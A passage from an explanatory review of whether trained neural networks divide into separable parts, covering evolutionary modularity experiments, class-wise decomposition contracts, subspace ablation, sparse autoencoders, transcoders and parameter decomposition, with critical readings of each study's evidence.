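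| Median or share of trials | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from separate runs that started with perfect networks. Accuracy was higher with the second aim, even though it might be expected to interfere with the first. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because sparser networks have fewer weights to tune and a mutation in a modular network does less damage elsewhere.

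They also searched for the best network at every combination of wiring penalty and modularity, and found perfect networks throughout, both modular and not. As in the rotation example, selecting for accuracy alone did not favour the modular ones. The penalty pushed the population toward a region where most of the good designs happened to be modular.

Even so, in 44% of the trials with a connection cost, the network did not separate left from right. The cost also raised Q on a task that needed information from all eight pixels and so had no natural division, so sparse wiring can look modular without separating any jobs. These networks had at most 14 hidden neurons, and the results may not carry over to networks with millions of weights. In related simulations in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), networks developed modules within modules only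 when connections had a cost, even though the task was hierarchical with or without the cost.

The way a search makes changes also affects whether modules form. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the common practice of mutating a connection by adding a random number leads to modules only in special situations. Knowing the score and the network design is therefore not enough to predict the structure a search will produce.

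*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) directly compares evolution with ordinary training. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. A small network drew each image by computing the colour at every position. The researchers took a network that draws a skull and trained a second one, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the picture. The two pictures looked identical. In the evolved network, changing certain single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye, and the skull still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every such change distorted the picture without producing a meaningful variation.

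Kumar and colleagues thought it unlikely that the copy was merely a rotated version of an orderly network, because its neurons contained fine patterns that bore little resemblance to a skull, and because changing its weights along random directions had equally disorderly effects. This is decent evidence against a simple rotation in this network, but it doesn't rule out every other change of coordinates. The paper examines only three images in detail, and Picbreeder differed from ordinary training in several ways at once, including that its networks grew as they evolved and that people judged the results. The skull example establishes that networks with identical behaviour can be very different internally, but we can't infer from it how often training produces disorderly networks.

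### Not guaranteed, but not absent

Training on an ordinary loss does not guarantee separable parts, because separable and inseparable networks can have the same loss. A trained network may still have separable parts, since some of the forces described here favour separation, such as a nonlinearity combined with a limit on energy. The strength of these forces depends on the data and the network's design.

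The argument that modular solutions are rare needs qualifying, because separation by neurons can be rare while separation by subspaces is common. In the two-neuron example, almost none of the rotations give each neuron its own signal, yet all of them separate the signals exactly along the right directions. Saha and colleagues studied a network trained on several tasks and reported no separation by neurons but clear separation after a change of coordinates. Allowing more changes of coordinates makes the search more flexible, though, so it may find a division that fits only the examples it used. Testing the division requires deleting the proposed part and checking, on inputs not used in the search, that one job fails and the other survives.

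## Experiments that cut trained networks into parts

The most informative experiments on trained networks remove a proposed part, or run it on its own, and measure what changes. Researchers took a few years to settle on such tests. Early on, some judged a division by its connections alone, and others by whether the pieces still classified test images correctly.

### Clusters, masks and class modules

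In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for something like Simon's near-decomposability in the weights. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons (or channels, in image networks) as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. A standard algorithm then split the graph into 12 clusters with as little weight as possible crossing between them. They counted the split as a success if its score for crossing weight was lower than the scores for copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer.

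Six large image classifiers passed, each scoring better than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but some of the margins were tiny. Dividing the score by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of it. This share is 34.4% for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, against 34.9% for the shuffled copies. For the older VGG-16 it is 65%, against 68%. For Simon's building, with its three rooms as clusters, it is about 1%, so the networks' clusters are detectable but far from independent.

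The clustering seems to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, the networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, while all ten that memorised the labels without dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training) were more clustered than theirs. It is less clear that the clusters correspond to tasks. A network trained on both handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines had a clustering score between those of networks trained on either alone, although the researchers had expected it to form a region for each and so be more clustered than both.

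Finding clusters from weights alone does not show what each cluster does. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a test in which the experimenter sets every weight into or out of a cluster to zero and compares the accuracy lost on each class. If accuracy falls far more on some classes than on others, the cluster probably helps to recognise those classes.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with a task and looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network and gave every weight a switch that could keep or remove it. They then trained the switches on one task, with a penalty for each weight kept, until only the weights needed for that task remained. They judged the network by whether it used different weights for different tasks and reused the same weights for identical ones.

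The networks did reasonably well at keeping different functions separate but badly at reusing the same function. In one experiment, a network had to compute two separate sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, which a programmer would handle by calling one adder twice. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, learned two adders instead. Removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on it to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. The two adders can be separated, but an engineer would have to check the same function twice. Csordás and colleagues concluded that two tasks are more likely to share weights because they have the same inputs and outputs than because they are the same operation.

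They also found weights in image networks that only one class needed. Removing those for the "airplane" class made the network misclassify aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan divided networks by class, starting with simpler networks in 2020 and extending the method to image networks in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). Their method finds the section of a trained network responsible for one class and turns it into a separate yes-or-no classifier. A developer can then combine such modules into a new classifier, or swap a faulty one for a better one. They judged the method by whether it kept accuracy through these operations. Dividing a network lowered accuracy slightly, while reusing or replacing modules within one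 dataset gave higher accuracy than the original model.

### A contract for dividing a classifier

Test accuracy is a weak check on a division because two equally accurate classifiers can draw the borders between classes in different places. Lee, Seong and colleagues raise this objection to the class-module work in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (April 2026), and replace accuracy with a contract of three conditions that a division must meet at once.

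The reassembled parts must agree with the original classifier near its decision boundaries, where a small change to the input can change the answer. Distance to a boundary is hard to compute, so Lee and colleagues use the gap between the two highest class scores. If a classifier gives a news story 4.1 for "sport" and 3.9 for "business", the gap is 0.2 and the story is a borderline case. The experiments use the fifth of inputs with the smallest gaps and allow disagreement on at most 10% of them. A divided model that changed 21% of the answers in that fifth and none elsewhere would fail this test, but it would change only about 4% of answers overall, which could easily go unnoticed in a test of average accuracy.

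The parts must also differ from one another. Any two parts may overlap by at most 0.5, where overlap is the number of units both parts use divided by the number that at least one uses. For example, two parts with six units each, three of them shared, overlap by 3/9, or 0.33. Finally, each part must leave out at least 30% of the original network.

The researchers build the parts from copies of the whole network, one for each class. They generate extra inputs near the decision boundary by nudging an example until its label flips, then repeatedly halving the distance between the two versions while keeping one on each side. They add on-off switches to each copy, usually one per neuron or channel, and keep the original weights frozen while training the switches to preserve the copy's answers and remove half of the units. To classify an input, the divided model runs every part and picks the class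 whose part gives the highest score.

Lee and colleagues tried this on two versions of BERT-small, a small Transformer language model. One sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and the other sorted news stories into four (AG News). They also tried it on two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the Transformer DeiT-small, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

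| Network and data | How the parts were chosen | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | Trained switches | 0.052 | 0.363 | Pass |
| BERT-small, AG News | Trained switches | 0.213 | 0.395 | Fail |
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | Trained switches, starting from the largest weights | 0.127 | 0.922 | Fail |
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | Fail |
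| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 | Fail |
| ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | Trained switches | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |

Wanda shrinks networks by scoring each weight on its size and on how active its input usually is, then deleting the lowest-scoring weights. When it removed single weights, its disagreement was only 0.0097, by far the best figure in the comparison, so a check based on answers alone would have ranked this division first. But its overlap was 0.994, which means that any two parts shared more than 99% of the weights they used between them. All 14 parts were essentially the same well-performing half of the network. Each could nominally handle its own class, but an engineer who studied one part would have studied practically all of them.

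### How much the one pass shows

The result on DBPedia-14 passes the test, with a disagreement of 0.052. Adding a statistical allowance for the limited sample raises this to 0.064, well under the limit of 0.1. The allowance covers sampling error but not the assumption that inputs with similar top scores are the ones close to a boundary. Each part has a clear interface, taking in the text and putting out a score, and has a job that someone can state.

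The low overlap shows that the parts aren't copies of each other, but not that any neuron specialises in one class. Each part keeps half of the units, and two random halves would overlap by about 0.33. The largest overlap among the 91 pairs of parts was 0.363, barely more than chance would produce. Training the switches must have achieved something, because random halves would presumably get many answers wrong. But the researchers did not test whether removing one part's neurons would leave the other classes unharmed.

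Individual parts also varied a great deal. The best part disagreed with the original on under 2% of its borderline inputs and the worst on 51%. Lee and colleagues explain that the whole still works because the final answer depends on all 14 scores, so the other parts can make up for a bad one. This makes analysis harder, because compositional reasoning needs guarantees for the parts, and here the evidence about the whole came from testing the whole. Even this successful division so far provides little evidence that properties combine, which is the fourth test of a useful part.

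The paper's abstract goes further than these results, stating that language Transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries under decomposition" and that vision models frequently do not. The evidence for the claim about language comes from one small model that passed on one dataset and failed on another, AG News. Disagreement on AG News was more than twice the limit overall and between 0.18 and 0.31 for each of the four classes. Lee and colleagues suggest that each part has to cover more material when there are fewer classes, but they add that the two datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary and that only a controlled study could isolate the cause.

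Lee and colleagues also conclude that a network's architecture determines whether it can be divided. This is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the same architecture passes once and fails once. DeiT and BERT are both Transformers, so comparing them changes the task as well as the details of the design. The two image networks failed in the same way. Switches that acted on whole neurons or channels kept the parts distinct but changed too many answers, while switches on single weights could preserve the answers only when the parts overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues tried several levels of pruning and several starting points, but no setting met both conditions. They attribute this to image classifiers relying on features that many classes share, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

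The paper also did not measure any gain in verification, the use of mathematical tools to prove properties of a network. According to the introduction, division "significantly improves the scalability" of such analysis, but the experiments include no verification runs or timings, and the closing sections list the connection as future work. Division would reduce the computation only if the amount a proof needs rises steeply enough with network size. Fourteen half-size parts add up to seven times the original network, and a proof about the final answer has to compare all their scores.

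### Separating functions by direction

These methods all look for parts made of neurons, channels or single weights, so they would find nothing to separate in the rotated two-neuron network. Saha and colleagues, writing in October 2026, searched for parts of that kind.

Their clearest results come from 256-neuron recurrent networks, each trained on 11 short tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. The researchers picked two unrelated tasks. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. A program then searched for a change of coordinates that splits the network's activity into three blocks: one that suffices for the first task, one that suffices for the second, and a remainder for everything else. To test the split, the researchers ran the network on new trials and set one block to zero at every time step.

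Their score for a double dissociation combines four drops in accuracy. Removing each block should produce a large drop in its own task and a small one in the other:

score = (smaller of the two intended drops) − (larger of the two unintended drops),

or zero if the result is negative. Using the smaller intended drop and the larger unintended one means that a split can't score well by separating only one of the tasks.

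Another of their experiments shows how the score works. Ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, and a signal indicated which to report. The intact networks were right on about 87% of trials.

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

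The intended drops are 36.4 points for motion and 31.4 for colour, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The score is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is better than it sounds, because guessing between the two possible answers on each trial gives 50%, which limits any split to a score of about 0.37. In the last row, removing the remainder lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so motion and colour also depend on parts of the network that belong to neither block.

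In the 11-task networks, the result depended on the activation function. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, groups of neurons separated the two tasks with a score of 0.59. With tanh, groups of neurons scored 0.00, and an automated search for better groups reached only 0.08. Allowing a rotation raised the score to 0.37, and a general linear map, which can also stretch and shear the coordinates, raised it to 0.47. Deleting neurons alone would therefore have missed the split in the tanh networks, as with the rotated pair.

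A map this flexible might be able to produce a split in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran controls. The results suggest that the method finds existing splits rather than creating them. In the motion-and-colour networks, the real maps scored 0.261, compared with an average of 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Pairs of tasks that share a computation also did not separate. For judging which stimulus is stronger and making the same judgement after a delay, the best score across all settings tried was 0.05 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network.

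The controls also show how much the results depend on which functions are chosen. Saha and colleagues chose the two functions in advance and needed examples labelled for both. The method can confirm that a network keeps two named functions separate, but it can't list all the functions a network has. An engineer could use it to test whether a pedestrian detector handles shape separately from lighting. It wouldn't reveal a third factor that nobody had thought of, such as reflections in a wet road.

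### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

The paper's experiments on vision and language models used retrieval, which tests whether inputs that share a property lie close together in a block of coordinates. The abstract, however, says that content separates from style in the vision models, and syntax from meaning in the language models, "under subspace ablation". The discussion section acknowledges that these experiments did not include ablation and proposes it as a next step.

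For vision, the test set combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles to make 10,000 images. Saha and colleagues took each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the "style" block and counted how many had the same style, then did the same in the "content" block. In Swin-Base, an image Transformer, there were about 16 times as many style matches in the style block as in the content block, and five times as many content matches in the content block as in the style block. Blocks made of neurons gave ratios close to one, meaning no separation. With randomly assigned labels, the ratios stayed close to one even for the most flexible maps.

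For language, the researchers tested how well each block could find the one sentence that matched a given sentence in grammar among 70 that matched it in meaning, and the reverse. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the syntax block was about 18 times as good as the meaning block at finding matches in grammar, and the meaning block was nearly five times as good as the syntax block at finding matches in meaning. Blocks of neurons again showed no difference.

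These effects are substantial, and they occur in networks far larger than the recurrent ones, but they show where information lies, not whether the network uses it. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues used an older technique to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal. That direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the signal, yet deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The vision and language blocks might also hold information that the networks can do without. Until someone deletes the style block and checks that the network still recognises objects, the claim that these models have separable functions goes beyond the evidence.

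In the retrieval tests, no map separated content from style by much in ResNets, and both ratios for ResNet-50 were about 1.2. Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks store style in a form that linear directions don't capture well.

### Why both studies can be right

Lee and colleagues found that most of their networks were hard to divide, while Saha and colleagues found separable functions where earlier methods had detected none. These results are compatible because the two teams tried to separate different things and tested the parts for different properties.

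Lee and colleagues divided one task into its classes. A classifier that tells cats, dogs and horses apart can benefit from using the same detectors for fur, legs and eyes for all three, so it may have no separate part that could recognise cats on its own. Saha and colleagues got their best scores from two tasks chosen because they share nothing, and when they tried tasks that overlap, their method failed too. Together, the two papers suggest that unrelated functions can often be separated but related ones often can't.

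The class-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found in image networks are consistent with this account. A network can recognise a class using mostly shared weights and a few that only that class needs. Removing those few then harms recognition of that class alone, as they observed, but a part that can recognise the class by itself must also include many of the shared weights.

The parts in the two studies also have to meet different standards. In the work by Lee and colleagues, each part has to run by itself, from raw input to final score, and the parts together have to reproduce the original's hardest decisions. A subspace stays inside the working network, and the only requirement is that removing it harms one job and spares the other. Whatever the two jobs share can stay in the remainder. A subspace is useful for diagnosis or for switching off one function, but it doesn't give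 an engineer a smaller component to analyse or verify, because computing its contents still requires all the earlier layers. It also has no narrow interface, since every neuron in the next layer may take input from it.

Some of the failed divisions might succeed after a change of coordinates. The switches that Lee and colleagues used can remove neurons, channels or weights but can't remove a direction that runs across many neurons, so classes that separate only by direction would have looked inseparable. Nobody has yet tried changing coordinates on their networks and classes. The weak separation of content and style in ResNets suggests that changing coordinates might not be enough for ResNet-34, though separating content from style is a different task from separating cats from dogs.

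### Whether the same parts return after retraining

Engineers retrain detectors regularly, for instance to add images from a new city, so it matters in practice whether the parts stay the same. None of these studies tested this directly, which would mean training the same design several times from different random starting weights, finding the parts in each network and checking that matching parts do the same jobs.

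Two studies come close to testing whether retraining a network produces the same parts. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks for the same job and found that they overlapped by 93%. Both masks in each pair came from the same trained network, so the overlap shows that the search gives repeatable results but not what a second round of training would produce. Filan and colleagues trained most of their smaller networks five times and got similar clustering scores, but they didn't check whether the clusters themselves matched.

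The best evidence comes from the ten motion-and-colour networks, which Saha and colleagues trained from different random starts. With blocks of 15 dimensions, a general linear map could split every network. The scores averaged 0.277 and varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.026. So the two functions could be separated consistently in networks with this design and task. However, the researchers fitted a new map to each network and did not test whether a map from one would work in another. As with the rotated pair, there is little reason to expect that it would.

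An engineer who found a separate "lighting" subspace in one version of the braking system's detector could therefore reasonably look for one in the next. But they would have to repeat the search and the ablation tests on the new weights, and see the results, before reusing any safety argument that relied on the old subspace.

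## Reverse engineering of trained networks

Saha and colleagues had to name two functions before they could test whether a network keeps them separate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to discover what the parts are. Some look for parts in the activations and others in the weights. Most of this work concerns language models, which read text in short chunks called tokens and predict the next token.

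### Parts in the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to undo superposition, such as that in the triangle example, while the original network stays frozen. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the layer's activations **x** into a longer list of numbers, called latents,

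**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + b_enc),

where the function σ keeps the latents from going negative and leaves most of them at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value:

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + b_dec.

Training minimises the squared difference between **x** and **x̂**, plus a penalty for using many latents at once.

For the triangle, the encoder and decoder can both use the three spoke directions. If only the second feature is present, setting the encoder's negative readings to zero leaves a single 1. The decoder multiplies the second spoke by that 1, which restores the neurons' values of −0.5 and 0.87. One latent is active, and it represents one feature. Training does not label the feature, so researchers look at the inputs that activate the latent most and write a label for it, or have a language model do so.

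The method relies on features appearing separately often enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no training objective based on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if adults and prams always appear together in a detector's training images, a single latent for "adult with pram" can reconstruct the activations as well as two separate latents.

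### From features to circuit graphs

An autoencoder shows what a layer holds but not how the network computed it. A transcoder comes closer to showing the computation. It receives the input of a block of neurons and learns to predict the block's output, again through a long list of mostly inactive latents, so each latent links a pattern in the block's input to a pattern in its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Once transcoders replace all the blocks, an analyst can draw an attribution graph for a single input, with the active latents as points and their influence on each other as links. These graphs are one way to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network that drive particular behaviours.

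*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) credits these tools with major advances but identifies two weaknesses. An attribution graph gives the strength of each influence on one input but not the rule behind it, so nobody can calculate the network's output from the graph alone. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the block it replaces, often with more capacity, so it may produce the right output in a different way from the block.

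The paper measures how much the second weakness matters. The researchers trained transcoders for all four layers of a small language model to match the model's final output. The intact model had a prediction error of 2.71, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 7%. In one version, each transcoder worked from activations that the earlier transcoders had already distorted. Together, the best set of these transcoders raised the error by only 0.32. When the researchers fed such transcoders the original network's undistorted activations instead, the error rose by between 1.6 and 2.2, so the correct token typically received between a fifth and a ninth of the probability that the intact model gave it. These transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's mistakes. In an engineered system, this would be a coupling missing from the interface specifications,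 since each part works only next to particular neighbours.

Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. Each raised the error by 0.13 to 0.19 when used as the only replacement, and all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids the stand-in network by dividing the original weights. Its basic piece is a rank-one matrix, which has one direction for reading and one for writing. The piece measures how far its input points along the reading direction **V** and outputs that amount of the writing direction **U**. A weight matrix is then a sum of such pieces:

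W ≈ **U**₁**V**₁ᵀ + **U**₂**V**₂ᵀ + … + **U**_C**V**_Cᵀ.

The incoming weights of the rotated two-neuron network make a convenient example.

| | From s₁ | From s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To n₁ | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| To n₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Splitting this table by rows gives one piece per neuron, and splitting it by columns gives one piece per signal. In both cases, the pieces add up to the original table. But if s₂ is zero, the column split needs only its first piece to produce the right activations, whereas the row split needs both. Preferring the split that uses fewer pieces on a typical input therefore recovers the two signals, which deleting neurons one at a time had missed. The method also allows more pieces than rows or columns, so it can in principle handle features in superposition.

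Many sums give the same matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them with four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, the network needs only a few of them to produce its output.
- On that input, an experimenter can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Without it, someone could create a separate piece for each training input that produces the right output for that input alone, then add one leftover piece to make the total correct. This would meet the first two requirements but explain nothing about the network. It fails the third because switching on the pieces for other inputs would make the output wrong.

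The same requirement is meant to let analysts combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on a daytime image and another set accounts for the output on a night image, both sets together should still give the right output on both images. An analyst could then, in principle, build up from single cases to an account of the whole network, which would meet the fourth test of a useful part.

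### Checking removals by estimate, at random and by attack

Nobody can try every combination of removals, and the three main versions of the method deal with this differently. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated each component's importance from gradients, which predict how the output would respond to a small change. For each input, it kept a fixed number of the most important components and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that gradient estimates are often poor, that the user has to guess in advance how many components each input needs, and that every component takes as much memory as the whole network.

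Their stochastic version replaced these large components with rank-one pieces. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a rank-one piece needs 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A small trained function predicts the importance of each piece on each input, from 0 for removable to 1 for essential. The program then multiplies the piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and training reduces any resulting change in the output. A penalty on importance keeps the function from giving every piece a value of 1. The method recovered the known mechanisms in a set of toy networks, including two on which the attribution-based version had failed.

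*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) is an intermediate step towards real models. Christensen and Smith recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy Transformer that copies a token from earlier in a sequence. They also applied the method to GPT-2-small, an early language model, but tested only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one sentence while hardly affecting the other. Two sentences are too few to show much about the rest of the model.

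Removing supposedly unneeded pieces at random rarely tests the most damaging combination. The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore also searches for that combination and trains the decomposition to withstand its removal.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The researchers applied this version to a four-layer Transformer with 67 million weights. They left out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, which hold more than half of the weights, and decomposed the remaining 24 matrices. About 10,000 pieces were in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of them, or 2%, at each position in the text.

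Keeping only the needed pieces raised the prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94. The intact model had reached about that error after 12% of its training computation, so the pieces account for much of what the model does but miss many of its later refinements. The result is less encouraging when the removal is deliberately chosen to be harmful. The table gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, after searches of increasing length for such a removal. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical.

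| Search steps | Distance from the original model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8 in the usual form of this measure. So after 160 steps, removing pieces labelled as unneeded left the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

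This means that an analyst can't safely ignore the pieces labelled as unneeded when combining explanations. It doesn't mean the original model is fragile, since every piece is present at full strength when the model runs normally. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring total robustness would be too strict, because an attacker can exploit tiny interference among thousands of idle pieces. They suggest that a decomposition should survive the removals analysts are likely to make, but acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough. Their criterion seems sensible for research, but someone writing a contract for a safety-critical part would need a firmer answer.

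The pieces gave a lower prediction error than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output. In one such comparison, the transcoders raised the error by 0.23 and the pieces by 0.42. But the pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three testing arrangements, while the transcoders had large failures when training and testing differed.

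### What the pieces do, and one edit by hand

Many pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as newlines, words like "and" and "or", or the start of an emoticon. Some also span several of the components that the designers defined. A Transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, and designers divide each layer into heads (six in this model). Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that directs attention to the preceding tokens in several heads at once. Removing the pair's joint contribution destroyed this behaviour in every head that had clearly shown it. Treating each head as a module would therefore split this function into several parts.

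A second example concerns closing brackets. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the symbol ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers found a graph of just 14 pieces that makes the same prediction when everything else is simply removed. Deleting two of these pieces from the full model cuts the probability to 0.046. But the small graph fails completely under adversarial removal, so it identifies a real pathway but leaves out much of the computation. A similar graph, for predicting the bracket one letter earlier, had 162 pieces when the researchers pruned it to withstand such removals.

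The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its writing direction so that it promotes the letter "o", which turns the emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but the conventional method, a small trained correction to the same matrix, caused fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, it caused fewer side effects in nearby text but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they picked an easy case. The edit shows that a piece can have a predictable effect, but the comparison gives no practical reason yet to edit this way when labelled examples are available.

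All of this work assumes that networks are modular. According to the paper, "Without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". The procedure would return a list of pieces for any network, so only tests of the pieces can show whether the assumption was justified. The small number of pieces needed per token supports it, but the collapse under longer attacks suggests that the separation is incomplete.

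The paper lists other limits. The researchers traced only a few behaviours. Their graphs, like those built from transcoders, show influence but not the rules of the computation. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs. There is no general measure of how simple a piece is, although simplicity is one of the four requirements.

### Do the same parts come back?

If a sparse autoencoder finds the network's real units, a larger one should add missing units and leave the others unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then rebuilt the activations. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder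 already had, often divided more finely. In earlier work by other researchers, one latent for base64, a text encoding, split into three in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Larger autoencoders also merge features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They attribute such combinations to the penalty on active latents. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the latents' values, representing a blue square with separate latents incurs a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" latent, with a direction of length 1 halfway between them, incurs a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with enough latents can therefore reduce its penalty by learning nine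 combinations of three colours and three shapes instead of the six basic features. A latent for "pedestrian at night" in a detector might likewise result from the autoencoder's penalty and not represent a unit that the detector uses.

Changing only an autoencoder's random starting weights also changes the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They matched each latent in one with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The pairs shared 42% of about 32,000 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. Across nine autoencoders for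 the smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of these unshared latents had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that people would recognise.

In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, the overlap increased with longer training and with an older design that penalises the sum of the latents' values. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% agreement for that design in smaller autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose still conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide the activations, but not the only correct one. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The problem remains, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates: "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

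Parameter decomposition addresses the objection about splitting better than the one about repeatability. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra latents. Only 2.7% of pieces had more than one match between the smallest and largest decompositions, compared with 57% of latents between a small and a large transcoder.

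Across random starts, however, the average similarity between a piece and its closest counterpart was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions, and 0.28 for whole pieces, where both directions must match. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81, though those trained on the final output did no better than the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions, and they value faithfulness to the computation above agreement between runs.

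These comparisons all reran the tool on an unchanged network, so retraining the network itself would be a harder test of stability.

### When several explanations fit

Even a perfect search may not lead to a unique answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six units. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1.

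| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | Always 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. The unit v₁ alone reproduces this output. The units v₂ and v₄ together also reproduce it, because x₂ can be worked out from x₁ and whether the inputs differ. Five different circuits reproduce the output on every input, and each stops doing so if any unit or group of units is removed from it. One supports the explanation "the network copies x₂", and the other four support "the network compares the inputs and corrects for x₁".

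In the full network, v₁ and v₂ are both necessary, even though neither belongs to every sufficient circuit. Deleting v₁ makes the output always 0, and deleting v₂ makes it depend on x₁.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A safety argument needs only one sound explanation, just as a theorem needs only one proof. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so reliably may be good enough. The danger lies in concluding from one explanation that the network has no other mechanism. Suppose an analyst finds a circuit in the pedestrian detector that recognises people by their outlines, and shows that it reproduces the detector's answers on the test images. That wouldn't rule out a second mechanism that responds to the pavement behind them, which might determine the detector's answer on a road without a pavement.

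### How hard the search is

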